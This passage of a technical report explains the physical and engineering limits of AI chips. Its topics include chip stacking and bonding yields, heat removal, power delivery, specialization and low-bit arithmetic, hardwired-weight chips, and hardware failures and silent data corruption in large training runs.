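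The finest connections require bonding whole wafers and cutting them apart afterwards, because the machine has to align them only once. But this also bonds defective dies to working ones. If 82% of the dies on each wafer work, only 67% of the pairs do. Placing tested dies one by one avoids that waste, but it is slower and less precise. At the ECTC packaging conference in May 2026, the best result for single dies was connections 1 micrometer apart, compared with 0.2 micrometers for whole wafers.

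### Processors the size of a wafer

The American company Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece and prints wires across the gaps between exposures. Its WSE-3 processor measures 46,225 square millimeters, 54 times the reticle limit. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, it would have about 46 defects and a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰ of having none. Cerebras therefore designs the processor to tolerate defects. The WSE-3 has 900,000 active cores of about 0.05 square millimeters each, so a defect usually disables only one core, and the network sends data around it.

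The wafer holds 44 GB of SRAM, so the 70-billion-weight model from the memory calculations would fit on two wafers at 8 bits per weight. But sending a bit 21.5 centimeters from one side of a wafer to the other takes about 5.4 picojoules, roughly as much as reading it from DRAM.

TSMC's system-on-wafer joins dies on a wafer-sized base after they have been tested, so defective dies can be left out. UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers* says that Tesla used the first version for its Dojo training tile and that a more complex version was due in 2027. TSMC now expects that version, SoW-X, in 2029, with 40 reticles' worth of silicon.

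### CMOS 2.0

The stacked products on sale join complete blocks, such as a processor and its cache. In a proposal called CMOS 2.0, imec would divide the processor itself into layers, or tiers, each with its own kind of transistor. Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025), in *CMOS 2.0*, explain why this could save energy. Some circuits drive long wires and need strong transistors. On an ordinary chip, these circuits determine the size of transistors everywhere, so most of the others are larger than necessary. CMOS 2.0 could put the strong transistors in one tier and small, dense ones in another. Further tiers could hold memory cells, or the circuits that store values between clock cycles.

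This requires connections almost as fine as a chip's own wiring. In May 2026, imec and the equipment maker EV Group presented bonded wafers with copper pads 200 nanometers apart, or about 25 million per square millimeter (imec, 2026). imec had reached a spacing of 400 nanometers in 2023 and 250 in 2025. At 200 nanometers, the pads have to line up to within about 50 nanometers, a quarter of the spacing, and the error was below 40 nanometers on every die. imec's *CMOS 2.0* also describes connections between the front and back of a thinned wafer that are 20 nanometers wide and 120 apart. These results come from test wafers, not working processors.

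Yield may be a bigger obstacle than precision. EMSNow reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, bonded wafers with links every 450 nanometers and got a 98% yield across 20 million links. That yield implies roughly one bad link per billion. A tier of 100 square millimeters with links every 200 nanometers would have 2.5 billion of them, so at the same failure rate only 8% of bonded pairs would have no bad link. Designers would have to use fewer links or include spares.

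Bonding whole wafers also prevents manufacturers from choosing good dies in advance. If each of four tiers had an 82% yield, only 45% of stacks would work, even with perfect bonding. Brunion and colleagues warn that yield could fall sharply as tiers are added, and that heat could limit the approach. They hope that specialized tiers will be simpler to make and so have fewer defects. Design software would also have to change, because today's tools cannot place the parts of one circuit across different kinds of tier.

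### Building one layer on top of another

Monolithic 3D integration builds the upper transistors directly on the finished lower layer, which avoids bonding. Making good silicon transistors normally requires temperatures of about 1,000 °C, which would destroy the wiring underneath, so everything above the first layer has to be made below about 400 °C (University of Illinois, *A new way to build chips*).

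Other materials can meet this limit. At SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer, researchers built carbon nanotube transistors and a type of memory called resistive RAM above ordinary silicon circuits, at no more than 415 °C. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundry Monolithic 3D* (2025) reports that the stacked design has four times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat design with the same footprint and delay. Both designs used 90 and 130 nanometer manufacturing processes that are about twenty years old, so the comparison isolates the benefit of stacking but does not show that the chip can compete with modern ones. Tom's Hardware's *Stanford-led team builds 3D AI chip at US foundry* reports that taller stacks improved performance up to twelvefold in simulations.

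The Illinois researchers kept silicon for the upper layers by transferring very thin sheets of it onto the chip. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* that this made circuits up to three times smaller. IBM instead made the lower transistors more heat-resistant. According to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), IBM presented silicon-germanium transistors in 2026 that remain stable above 900 °C, with silicon transistors built on top of them. This helps when transistors are stacked directly on each other, but copper wiring between the layers would still not withstand such heat.

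### Why stacks get hot

A stack of two identical dies produces twice the heat of a single die in the same area. Nearly all of it has to leave through the top, because the connections for power and data cover the bottom. An 800-square-millimeter die that uses 700 watts releases 87.5 watts per square centimeter. Two of them in a stack release 175, well above the practical limit of about 100 that Samavedam gives.

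Each layer between the transistors and the coolant makes the transistors hotter. The temperature rise across a layer is the heat flux multiplied by the layer's thermal resistance, which for a solid is its thickness divided by its conductivity. The table uses typical values for a chip under a metal lid, with a water-cooled metal block, called a cold plate, on top. The value for the bond between dies comes from *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026), an imec simulation study that assumed a layer 13 micrometers thick.

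| Layer | Resistance (°C per W/cm²) | Rise with one die (°C) | Rise with two dies (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond between the dies | 0.036 | – | 3 |
| Silicon, 0.775 mm | 0.06 | 5 | 11 |
| Thermal paste | 0.10 | 9 | 18 |
| Copper lid, 2 mm | 0.05 | 4 | 9 |
| Thermal paste | 0.10 | 9 | 18 |
| Cold plate and water | 0.20 | 18 | 35 |
| Total | | 45 | 92 |

With water at 40 °C, the single die runs at about 85 °C and the lower die of the pair at about 132 °C. Hotter transistors leak more current, which produces more heat, and they wear out sooner.

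The bonds matter more in a taller stack because each bond carries the heat of all the dies below it. The total temperature rise across the bonds therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of dies. It would be 32 °C for five of these dies and 142 °C for ten, even with a perfect cooler on top. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) adds that manufacturers thin the dies in a stack, which leaves less silicon to spread heat sideways. As a result, hot spots stay hot, and they are worst where they lie above one another.

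### Air, water and boiling

Air is a poor coolant because it holds little heat per liter. Removing 2,600 watts with a coolant that warms by 15 °C takes about 144 liters of air per second, or 0.04 liters of water per second. Air could still cool Nvidia's 700-watt H100, but the heat sinks and fans helped make a server with eight H100s about 36 centimeters tall.

A boiling liquid absorbs much more heat per kilogram than one that only gets warmer, and it keeps the surface it cools at a nearly even temperature. If the surface gets too hot, a film of vapor covers it and cooling drops sharply. On a plain surface this happens at very roughly 100 watts per square centimeter for water, and at less than 20 for many of the insulating liquids that can safely touch electronics. Rougher surfaces and pumped flow raise these limits.

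Running water directly over the silicon eliminates the need for the lid and both layers of paste. In the table's example, that would lower the temperature of the two-die stack from 132 to about 89 °C. TSMC tested this in 2025 on a package the size of 3.3 reticles. Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* reports that water flowing at 10 liters per minute removed more heat than a lid and cold plate did.

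It is less clear how much more heat can be removed. Introl's *CoWoS and Advanced Packaging* (2025) gives a thermal resistance of 0.055 °C per watt at more than 2,600 watts, which together imply a rise of more than 143 °C, too much for a working chip. The resistance may apply to one die and the power to the whole package. The FPS Review's *TSMC Wants to Develop Chips with Built-In Water Cooling* describes an earlier TSMC experiment in which water in channels etched into the silicon removed 2,600 watts with a temperature difference of 63 °C, or 0.024 °C per watt. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its own etched channels removed heat up to three times as effectively as a cold plate.

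IBM has removed more than 500 watts per square centimeter from a single chip by attaching a cooler with channels 60 micrometers apart, according to Knickerbocker (2024). That is almost six times the heat flux of the single die in the example, so such a cooler could handle the heat from five stacked dies once that heat reached the top. The bonds would still trap heat lower in the stack. Cooling the inside of a stack would require channels between the dies, which would lengthen the vertical connections and take up space those connections need.

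### Can memory sit on top of the processor?

Placing HBM on top of the processor instead of beside it would save power and free the processor's edges for links to other chips. At the energy per bit estimated for DRAM stacked this way, the full traffic of eight HBM4 stacks would take about 90 to 115 watts, compared with 400 to 880 watts for stacks beside the processor.

However, the processor's heat would then have to pass through the memory. *A3D-MoE* (2025) reports that JEDEC's specifications require DRAM to stay below 95 °C, because its capacitors leak faster when hot. The single die in the table reaches 85 °C. Each DRAM die above it, with its bond, adds about 3.5 °C, so only about three layers would fit under the limit, even if the DRAM produced no heat. At half the processor power, the single die reaches 62 °C and each layer adds only 1.7 °C, which leaves room for about 18 layers.

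imec found the same trade-off in much more detailed simulations. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes a GPU with four stacks of 12 DRAM dies on top. It reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C for a package with the memory at the side and the same cooling. A combination of changes lowered the peak to 70.8 °C. They included merging the memory stacks, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the clock frequency alone brought the temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C, and AI training steps ran 28% slower. imec still expected more performance per unit of package area than with memory at the side, because four GPUs would fit in one package. The gain is in density, then, and each GPU is slower.

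Chen and colleagues tried turning the DRAM dies on edge, like books on a shelf, with strips of a heat-conducting material between them. Heat can then travel up the strips without crossing every die. A version with memory lying flat peaked at 121.7 °C. Upright dies with silicon strips and the same capacity, about 202 GB, peaked at 103.4 °C. Making the stack taller adds capacity but also heat, as does packing more dies into the same height:

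| Upright stack | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm, silicon strips | 202 | 58.8 | 103.4 |
| 5 mm, copper strips | 337 | 58.8 | 100.2 |
| 5 mm, copper strips, more dies | 506 | 88.2 | 112.7 |
| 5 mm, copper strips, more and thinner dies | 674 | 117.6 | 118.7 |
| 5 mm, diamond strips | 337 | 58.8 | 86.9 |

Of these designs, only the one with diamond stays below 95 °C, and diamond is expensive. Chen and colleagues also simulated training a 32-billion-weight model and found that the smallest stack was fast enough that arithmetic became the limit. They therefore recommend the 3-millimeter design. A different design might be better for generating text, where memory bandwidth is the limit.

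Ordinary HBM faces a milder version of this problem. Its stacks absorb heat from the processor next to them, and *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) notes that this heat can affect them more than the heat they produce themselves. The dies in a 16-layer stack are only about 50 micrometers thick, so they have more insulating oxide relative to silicon. Tom's Hardware reported from the Hot Chips conference that, according to SK Hynix, the thermal burden has increased 2.2 times over recent generations.

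### Getting power in

The power that a chip gives off as heat must first be delivered as electric current. A 700-watt die at 0.7 volts needs 1,000 amperes. If the path to it has a resistance of 0.05 milliohms, it loses 50 watts and 0.05 volts, or 7% of the supply voltage. Designers usually allow a loss of 10% between the voltage regulator and the transistors, according to imec. Two such dies in a stack need 2,000 amperes, and the same path would then lose 200 watts and 14% of the voltage. Some of that current also has to pass through one die to reach the other, and the vertical connections that carry it take up space that circuits could use. Backside power delivery reduced the voltage loss by 0.122 volts in imec's layout of a 2 nm mobile processor.

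Racks have the same problem. Four of Nvidia's H100 servers draw up to 41 kilowatts. A rack with 72 of its Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, and in March 2025 the company announced a 600-kilowatt rack for Rubin Ultra. A director at TSMC expects the total power of AI systems to rise about sixfold in five years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Chip-Level Microchannel Cooling as AI System Power Could Rise 6×* (2026).

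Cooling a 600-kilowatt rack with air that warms by 15 °C would take about 33 cubic meters of air per second. Water would take about 10 liters per second. At the 54 volts common in today's AI racks, the rack would draw 11,000 amperes, which would need very thick copper bars. Nvidia plans to distribute power at 800 volts instead, which cuts the current to 750 amperes and the loss in a given conductor by a factor of about 220. The voltage still has to come down to 0.7 volts near the chip, so the last few centimeters carry as much current as before.

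## How much more can specialized chips gain?

Heat and power delivery limit how much silicon can run at once, so designers also try to get more work out of each joule. Their main method has been specialization, or building a chip for a narrow range of tasks. Specialization accounts for most of the progress in AI chips since 2012, but some of its largest gains can happen only once.

### The cost of an instruction

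A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy on control. It has to fetch and decode each instruction, find the inputs and store the result, and fast processors also reorder instructions to avoid waiting. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the total for these steps at 250 picojoules per instruction in an ARM core that reorders instructions. Adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules, or about 0.01% of that.

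Accelerators spread each instruction's energy overhead over more arithmetic. In Dally's figures for Nvidia's GPUs, scaled to a 45 nm process, that overhead is about 30 picojoules whatever the instruction does.

| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Dot product of four pairs of numbers | 6 | 30 | 83% |
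| Small matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| Small matrix multiplication, 8-bit integers | 160 | 30 | 16% |

Google's TPUs take this further with systolic arrays, which are large grids of multipliers. In a common arrangement, each cell holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right every clock cycle, while partial sums move down. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to the sum from above. A grid of 128 by 128 cells takes in 128 inputs and does 16,384 multiplications per cycle, so it reads each input once and uses it 128 times. The cells also don't need their own instructions. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) reports that Google's first TPU was 80 times as energy-efficient as CPUs on neural networks.

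Specialized chips can gain little more by cutting overhead. If overhead uses 16% of a chip's energy, removing all of it would make the chip only 1.2 times as efficient.

### Where a decade of gains came from

Dally calculated that the peak speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose about a thousandfold in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the 2012 K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each gain could happen again.

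| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | Two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | About 1.2× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | Continues slowly |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | Depends on how many zeros a model tolerates |
| Die area | – | 2× | Yes, at the cost of more power and silicon |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

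Speed rose about 5,000-fold from the K20X to the B200 because energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold and power draw rose about fourfold.

The comparison also counts different operations, since the K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half the weights are zero. Leaving out number formats and sparsity reduces the 4,800-fold gain to 75-fold. Dally's split probably also understates the contribution of manufacturing. The B200 has about 208 billion transistors, 29 times as many as the K20X, but his factors for process and die area multiply to only six. Many of the extra transistors went into the matrix units, whose benefit he lists under complex instructions.

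Exploiting sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips do this only when two of every four neighboring weights are zero, because a fixed pattern keeps all the multipliers in use and makes the nonzero weights easy to locate. The gain is at most twofold, and many programs get less because developers first have to prune the model to fit the pattern. Dally suggests allowing more zeros and skipping zeros among activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers.

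### Fewer bits per number

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit multiplications. A multiplier circuit works in much the same way, so its energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's 45 nm figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, close to the factor of 16 expected from the square. Going from 16 bits to 4 should also cut the energy by a factor of about 16.

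The whole chip gains less from using fewer bits per number than its arithmetic circuits do. Memory usually dominates the area and power of accelerators, according to Dally, Turakhia and Han's *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, and the energy needed to store or move a number falls only in proportion to its bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts this energy fourfold. It could fall at most fourfold again, since a stored number needs at least one bit.

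Four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding becomes a serious problem. One remedy is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, which lets the 16 values cover just the range of that group. Another is to space the values unevenly. Dally puts the worst rounding error at 33% for 4-bit integers, 13% for a 4-bit floating-point format and 9% for a logarithmic one, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. The logarithmic format also turns multiplication into addition, but it makes addition harder.

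Nvidia built a 5 nm test chip that uses 4-bit integers with a scale factor for each group of values. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule with negligible loss of accuracy on the language model BERT, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits. But the test chip measures only 0.153 square millimeters, and it reached that figure at its lowest voltage with half its inputs set to zero. A full accelerator must also power its memory and links.

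Four bits can be enough for recent language models. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format. Training in 4 bits is harder, because rounding erases many small corrections to the weights. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with some sensitive layers kept at higher precision. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained at 8 bits.

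The evidence for using fewer than 4 bits is weaker. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025), whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size, but it has only 2 billion weights and uses 8 bits for activations. The chip startup Taalas compressed an existing model to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits and lost some quality, as its chief executive Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The company's next chip will use 4 bits. Most processors also lack circuits for calculations that mix precisions, so the software described in Microsoft's *Advances to low-bit quantization enable LLMs on edge devices* replaces the multiplications with lookups in a table of precomputed results.

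In 2024, Dally expected roughly another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement combined. That is far less than the 1,250-fold gain of the previous 12 years. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from software, through more efficient and more specialized models.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, at Princeton University, argued in 2019 that specialization would soon stop delivering large gains. There are only so many good ways to map a given computation onto a fixed number of transistors, so once designers have found them, further progress depends on more or better transistors. They called this limit the accelerator wall.

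To measure how close it was, they divided each chip's improvement by the improvement its transistors alone would explain:

specialization return = total gain / gain from transistors

The estimate of the denominator comes from a model fitted to the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's area and node to estimate how many transistors it has, and its power budget and clock frequency to estimate how many can run at once. It then adjusts for how fast and efficient the transistors are at that node.

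Bitcoin mining chips became 510 times faster per square millimeter over about three and a half years, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a return of 1.7 from better design. Video decoder chips became up to 64 times faster, yet the fastest ones had a return below 1, meaning they used their transistors less well than the first chip did. In five tests on video games, GPU frame rates rose four- to sixfold over six years, with returns of 0.95 to 1.44. Better design helped neural networks more. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, the return for two image recognition networks rose up to sixfold.

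Fuchs and Wentzlaff then fitted two curves to the best chips in each field, one assuming performance rises in proportion to what the transistors allow and the other assuming it rises with the logarithm of what they allow. They extended both curves to 5 nm, which they expected to be the last node.

| Application | Type of chip | Past gain in speed | Projected further gain in speed | Projected further gain in efficiency |
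|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | Fixed-function | 64× | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Game graphics | GPU | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition networks | FPGA | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining | Fixed-function | 600× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

AI chips have since gained much more than the neural network row suggests. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The B200, made on the same family of nodes as the projection's endpoint, performs about 2,500 trillion, or 20 times as many. That figure is converted from the headline number to 16 bits without sparsity. The comparison is loose because the projection concerned FPGAs and the B200 has two dies. The 16-bit performance of Google's TPUs rose about 50-fold between 2017 and 2025. AMD's *OCP 2026 Keynote Replay* gives the company's own estimate of a fourfold gain in AI energy efficiency from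 2024 to 2026, a much faster gain than transistors alone provide.

The underlying argument has held up better than the numbers. The B200 has ten times as many transistors as the V100, released seven years earlier, but its speed per transistor at 16 bits is only twice as high, and some of that gain comes from faster clocks. From the V100 to the A100 of 2020, 16-bit speed and transistor count both rose about 2.5-fold, so speed per transistor did not improve. Using 4-bit numbers and sparsity, the B200 is 16 times as fast per transistor as the V100 at 16 bits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count narrower numbers as specialization, so returns did keep rising, but three-quarters of that gain on a logarithmic scale came from number formats and sparsity. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, they noted that returns in deep learning were still improving and warned that gains from optimization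 do not recur.

### Can a better design replace a newer node?

*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about design, mainly because it finds that newer nodes help less than expected. It divides a program's running time into the shares limited by arithmetic (rc), memory bandwidth (rbw) and delay (rl), and applies Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (rbw/sbw + rc/sc + rl/sl)

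Each s is the speedup of its part. For a language model, the article takes rc as 0.64 and rl as 0.1, which leaves 0.26 for bandwidth. In this model, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because density rises 6.7 times and clock speed 2.2 times. Delay-limited work speeds up by about the square root of the density gain, or 2.6 times. Bandwidth stays the same. The overall speedup is 1/(0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039), or 2.9 times, compared with the 8 times expected from three nodes of Moore's law.

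This result depends mostly on the assumption that bandwidth stays fixed. With fixed bandwidth, even infinitely fast arithmetic would give a speedup of less than 3.4. Doubling the bandwidth would raise the predicted speedup from 2.9 to 4.7. The article holds bandwidth constant because designers can also attach faster memory to chips made at older nodes. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the node, but real accelerators usually gain bandwidth with each generation, so they benefit more from faster arithmetic. Tests on V100 and A100 GPUs came fairly close to the model's predictions, with a measured speedup of 2.1 for BERT against a predicted 2.3. These tests support the formula but cannot confirm its assumptions about 3 nm.

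The article's proposed chip, Galileo, would be made at 12 nm. It replaces the GPU's large register files and thread-handling hardware with a small circuit that rearranges matrices and simple cores that send data directly to one another. A version with 59% of the area of the 7 nm A100 GPU would run inference 2.5 times as fast as the A100 and training 2.2 times as fast. A larger version would run inference 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 and training 1.1 times as fast, though it would be slower at training BERT, for which the H100 uses 8-bit numbers.

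All of Galileo's figures come from simulation, and the article reports no manufactured chip, whereas the GPU figures come mostly from real machines running real software. The article's energy claims need particular caution because the chips' rated powers imply smaller gains. It claims that the smaller version is seven times as power-efficient as the A100 for inference, but the two chips' rated powers of 200 and 250 watts, combined with the speedup, imply only about threefold. For the larger version, it claims a 3.8-fold advantage, but the same calculation gives 1.4-fold. The results are good evidence that GPUs leave room for improvement, but much weaker evidence of how much of that improvement a working 12 nm chip would achieve.

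### Weights fixed in the chip

The most specialized AI chip runs a single model. Taalas's HC1 has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, built into its circuits, so it never has to fetch them from separate memory. Taalas lists an 815-square-millimeter die with 53 billion transistors, made on TSMC's 6 nm process, and reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for one user. At 4 bits per weight, a conventional chip would have to read 68 TB of weights per second to match that speed.

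Bajic says the HC1 is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. Taalas claims it is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). That figure is for a single user. GPUs gain a great deal from batching, so the HC1's advantage in total output per chip is smaller.

Each HC1 die holds 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips. Taalas's next chip, HC2, should hold about 20 billion, which would reduce that to 50. The company's figure of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, comes from a simulation, as kaitchup notes in *Taalas HC1*.

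Making a different chip for each part of a model is also expensive, because every design needs its own set of masks. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu et al., 2025) estimates that the masks for the 120-billion-weight gpt-oss model would cost at least $6 billion if each weight were built from transistors in the obvious way. The paper proposes storing the weights in the pattern of metal wires above the transistors instead. All the chips could then share 60 of 70 mask layers, including every layer that needs EUV, and the masks would cost about $54 million. The paper predicts roughly a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency over GPUs, but the processor is only a proposal. Taalas uses a similar method and changes just two of more than 100 layers for each new model.

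*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardwiring does not help with the key-value cache or the attention calculations that use it. Long contexts would therefore still need fast, writable memory. The paper proposes going further, with fixed analog hardware that performs the whole network's computation.

The main risk is that the model becomes obsolete before the chip does. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the HC1 appeared in February 2026 with a model from mid-2024. CNX Software (2026) reports that users can adjust the model's behavior with small sets of extra weights, but they cannot replace the model or change its basic design. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. If its cost figure is right, an operator could replace the chips every year for five years and still spend a quarter as much as on conventional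 hardware built once. That would work for a popular model with steady demand, but much less well for a laboratory that updates its models every few weeks. The chips would not help with training, because training constantly changes the weights.

AMD seems to see hardwired chips as a supplement to GPUs. In August 2026 it agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and it plans to combine Taalas's technology with AMD GPUs in larger systems (AMD, 2026).

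## How unreliable do chips become at scale?

A chip's energy use also depends on how much voltage it needs to work reliably. That voltage includes a safety margin, because transistors with the same design differ from one another and change as they age. Some errors still occur, and errors that are rare on any one chip become frequent in a job that uses 100,000 chips at once.

### Why transistors differ and age

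Manufacturers traditionally set a transistor's threshold voltage by adding foreign atoms, called dopants, to the channel. These atoms land at random, so if a channel holds N of them on average, the number varies by about √N from one transistor to the next. A channel one micrometer long and wide and 0.1 micrometers deep, with 10¹⁷ dopant atoms per cubic centimeter, holds about 10,000, give or take 1%. A cubic channel 20 nanometers on a side, with ten times the concentration, holds about 8, give or take 35%.

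FinFETs and nanosheets avoid most of this problem because their channels need almost no dopants. But the edges of printed lines still wander by a nanometer or so, which is about 7% of the length of a 15-nanometer gate. A standard rule gives the spread in threshold voltage as

σ = A / √(W × L)

where W and L are the channel's width and length, and A depends on the manufacturing process. With A at 1 millivolt-micrometer, a channel 100 nanometers wide and 15 long has a spread of about 26 millivolts. Among ten billion such transistors, the most extreme one is about 165 millivolts from the average. Logic signals pass through many transistors in a row, so much of the variation averages out. An SRAM cell gets no such averaging, so one bad transistor can ruin it.

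Aging adds to these differences. Electric fields push charge into the insulator under the gate, where some of it sticks and raises the threshold voltage. Fast electrons damage the insulator near the drain. Current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wires, which thins them in places and raises their resistance.

### The cost of voltage margin

Designers cope by supplying more voltage than a typical new chip needs. The extra voltage covers slow transistors, several years of aging, and brief dips in the supply when many circuits switch at once. Suppose a typical chip would work at 0.65 volts, but the designer specifies 0.75. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the margin raises it by a factor of (0.75/0.65)², or 1.33. Manufacturers can save some of this extra energy by testing each chip and setting its voltage individually. Removing the whole margin would improve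 efficiency by only a third in this example, and the gain could not be repeated.

### Crashes, bit flips and silent errors

Some faults crash the program, so operators notice immediately. Others flip a bit in memory, for example when a particle from a cosmic ray strikes a cell. Memory chips and processors guard against this with error-correcting codes. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. If it detects an error it cannot correct, it usually stops the program.

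Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that error-correcting codes protect memory but not arithmetic. They can detect a change in stored bits but not a wrong result from a multiplier.

Google and Facebook (now Meta) published the first large studies of silent corruption in 2021. Google's study, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines and traced them to small manufacturing defects. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes Hochschild on a core that encrypted data wrongly, so that only the same core could decrypt it.

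*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective CPUs, very roughly one per thousand machines. Earlier studies, which simulated random faults, had suggested about one in a million. The defects Facebook found were also repeatable. In one case, files went missing from a database because a machine sometimes calculated their size as zero. The machine's logs showed no errors. Engineers ran the program on one core at a time and found that core 59 always gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, though it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. They then reduced 430,000 lines of machine-level code to a 60-line test that reproduced the fault, and used it to find other defective machines.

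GPUs have similar defects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from the Chinese company ByteDance. When they repeated the calculation that had exposed them, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million times. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many failed only on particular operations and input values. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The sample is small, but the timing suggests that aging matters as well as manufacturing defects.

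### Failures in large training runs

Most large training runs are synchronous, so all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, and one failure can stop the whole job. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) puts Meta's hardware failures at one every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance.

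Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to Meta's training. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), faulty GPUs and the links between them accounted for 30.1% of the interruptions, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 17.2%. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

The table compares that run with newer data from two other papers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes later work at Meta, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a small cluster of newer B200 GPUs. The last column assumes eight GPUs per server.

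| Job | GPUs | Interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 2.3 per day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 |

These figures show no clear trend, and 17 failures are too few to tell whether B200s are less reliable than H100s. A B200 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so even at the same failure rate per chip it would fail less often per FLOP.

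Memory has become a larger part of the problem. HBM was the leading cause of interruptions in the later Meta run, at 22.9%, while the share from faulty GPU arithmetic had fallen to 7.4%. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which could explain most of the increase. Network links also fail, and *MCCL* (2026) notes that if each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will probably have its first link failure within half an hour.

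Silent corruption is much rarer than crashes. *Gemini* (2023) estimated that it would affect Google's largest training runs every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, which would be about one every 19 hours on 100,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. One was a flipped bit in HBM that the error-correcting code had missed.

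These errors also take longer to trace. In the later Meta run, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

### Checkpoints and restarts

To limit the work lost to failures, a training job regularly saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model and its training state). After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time.

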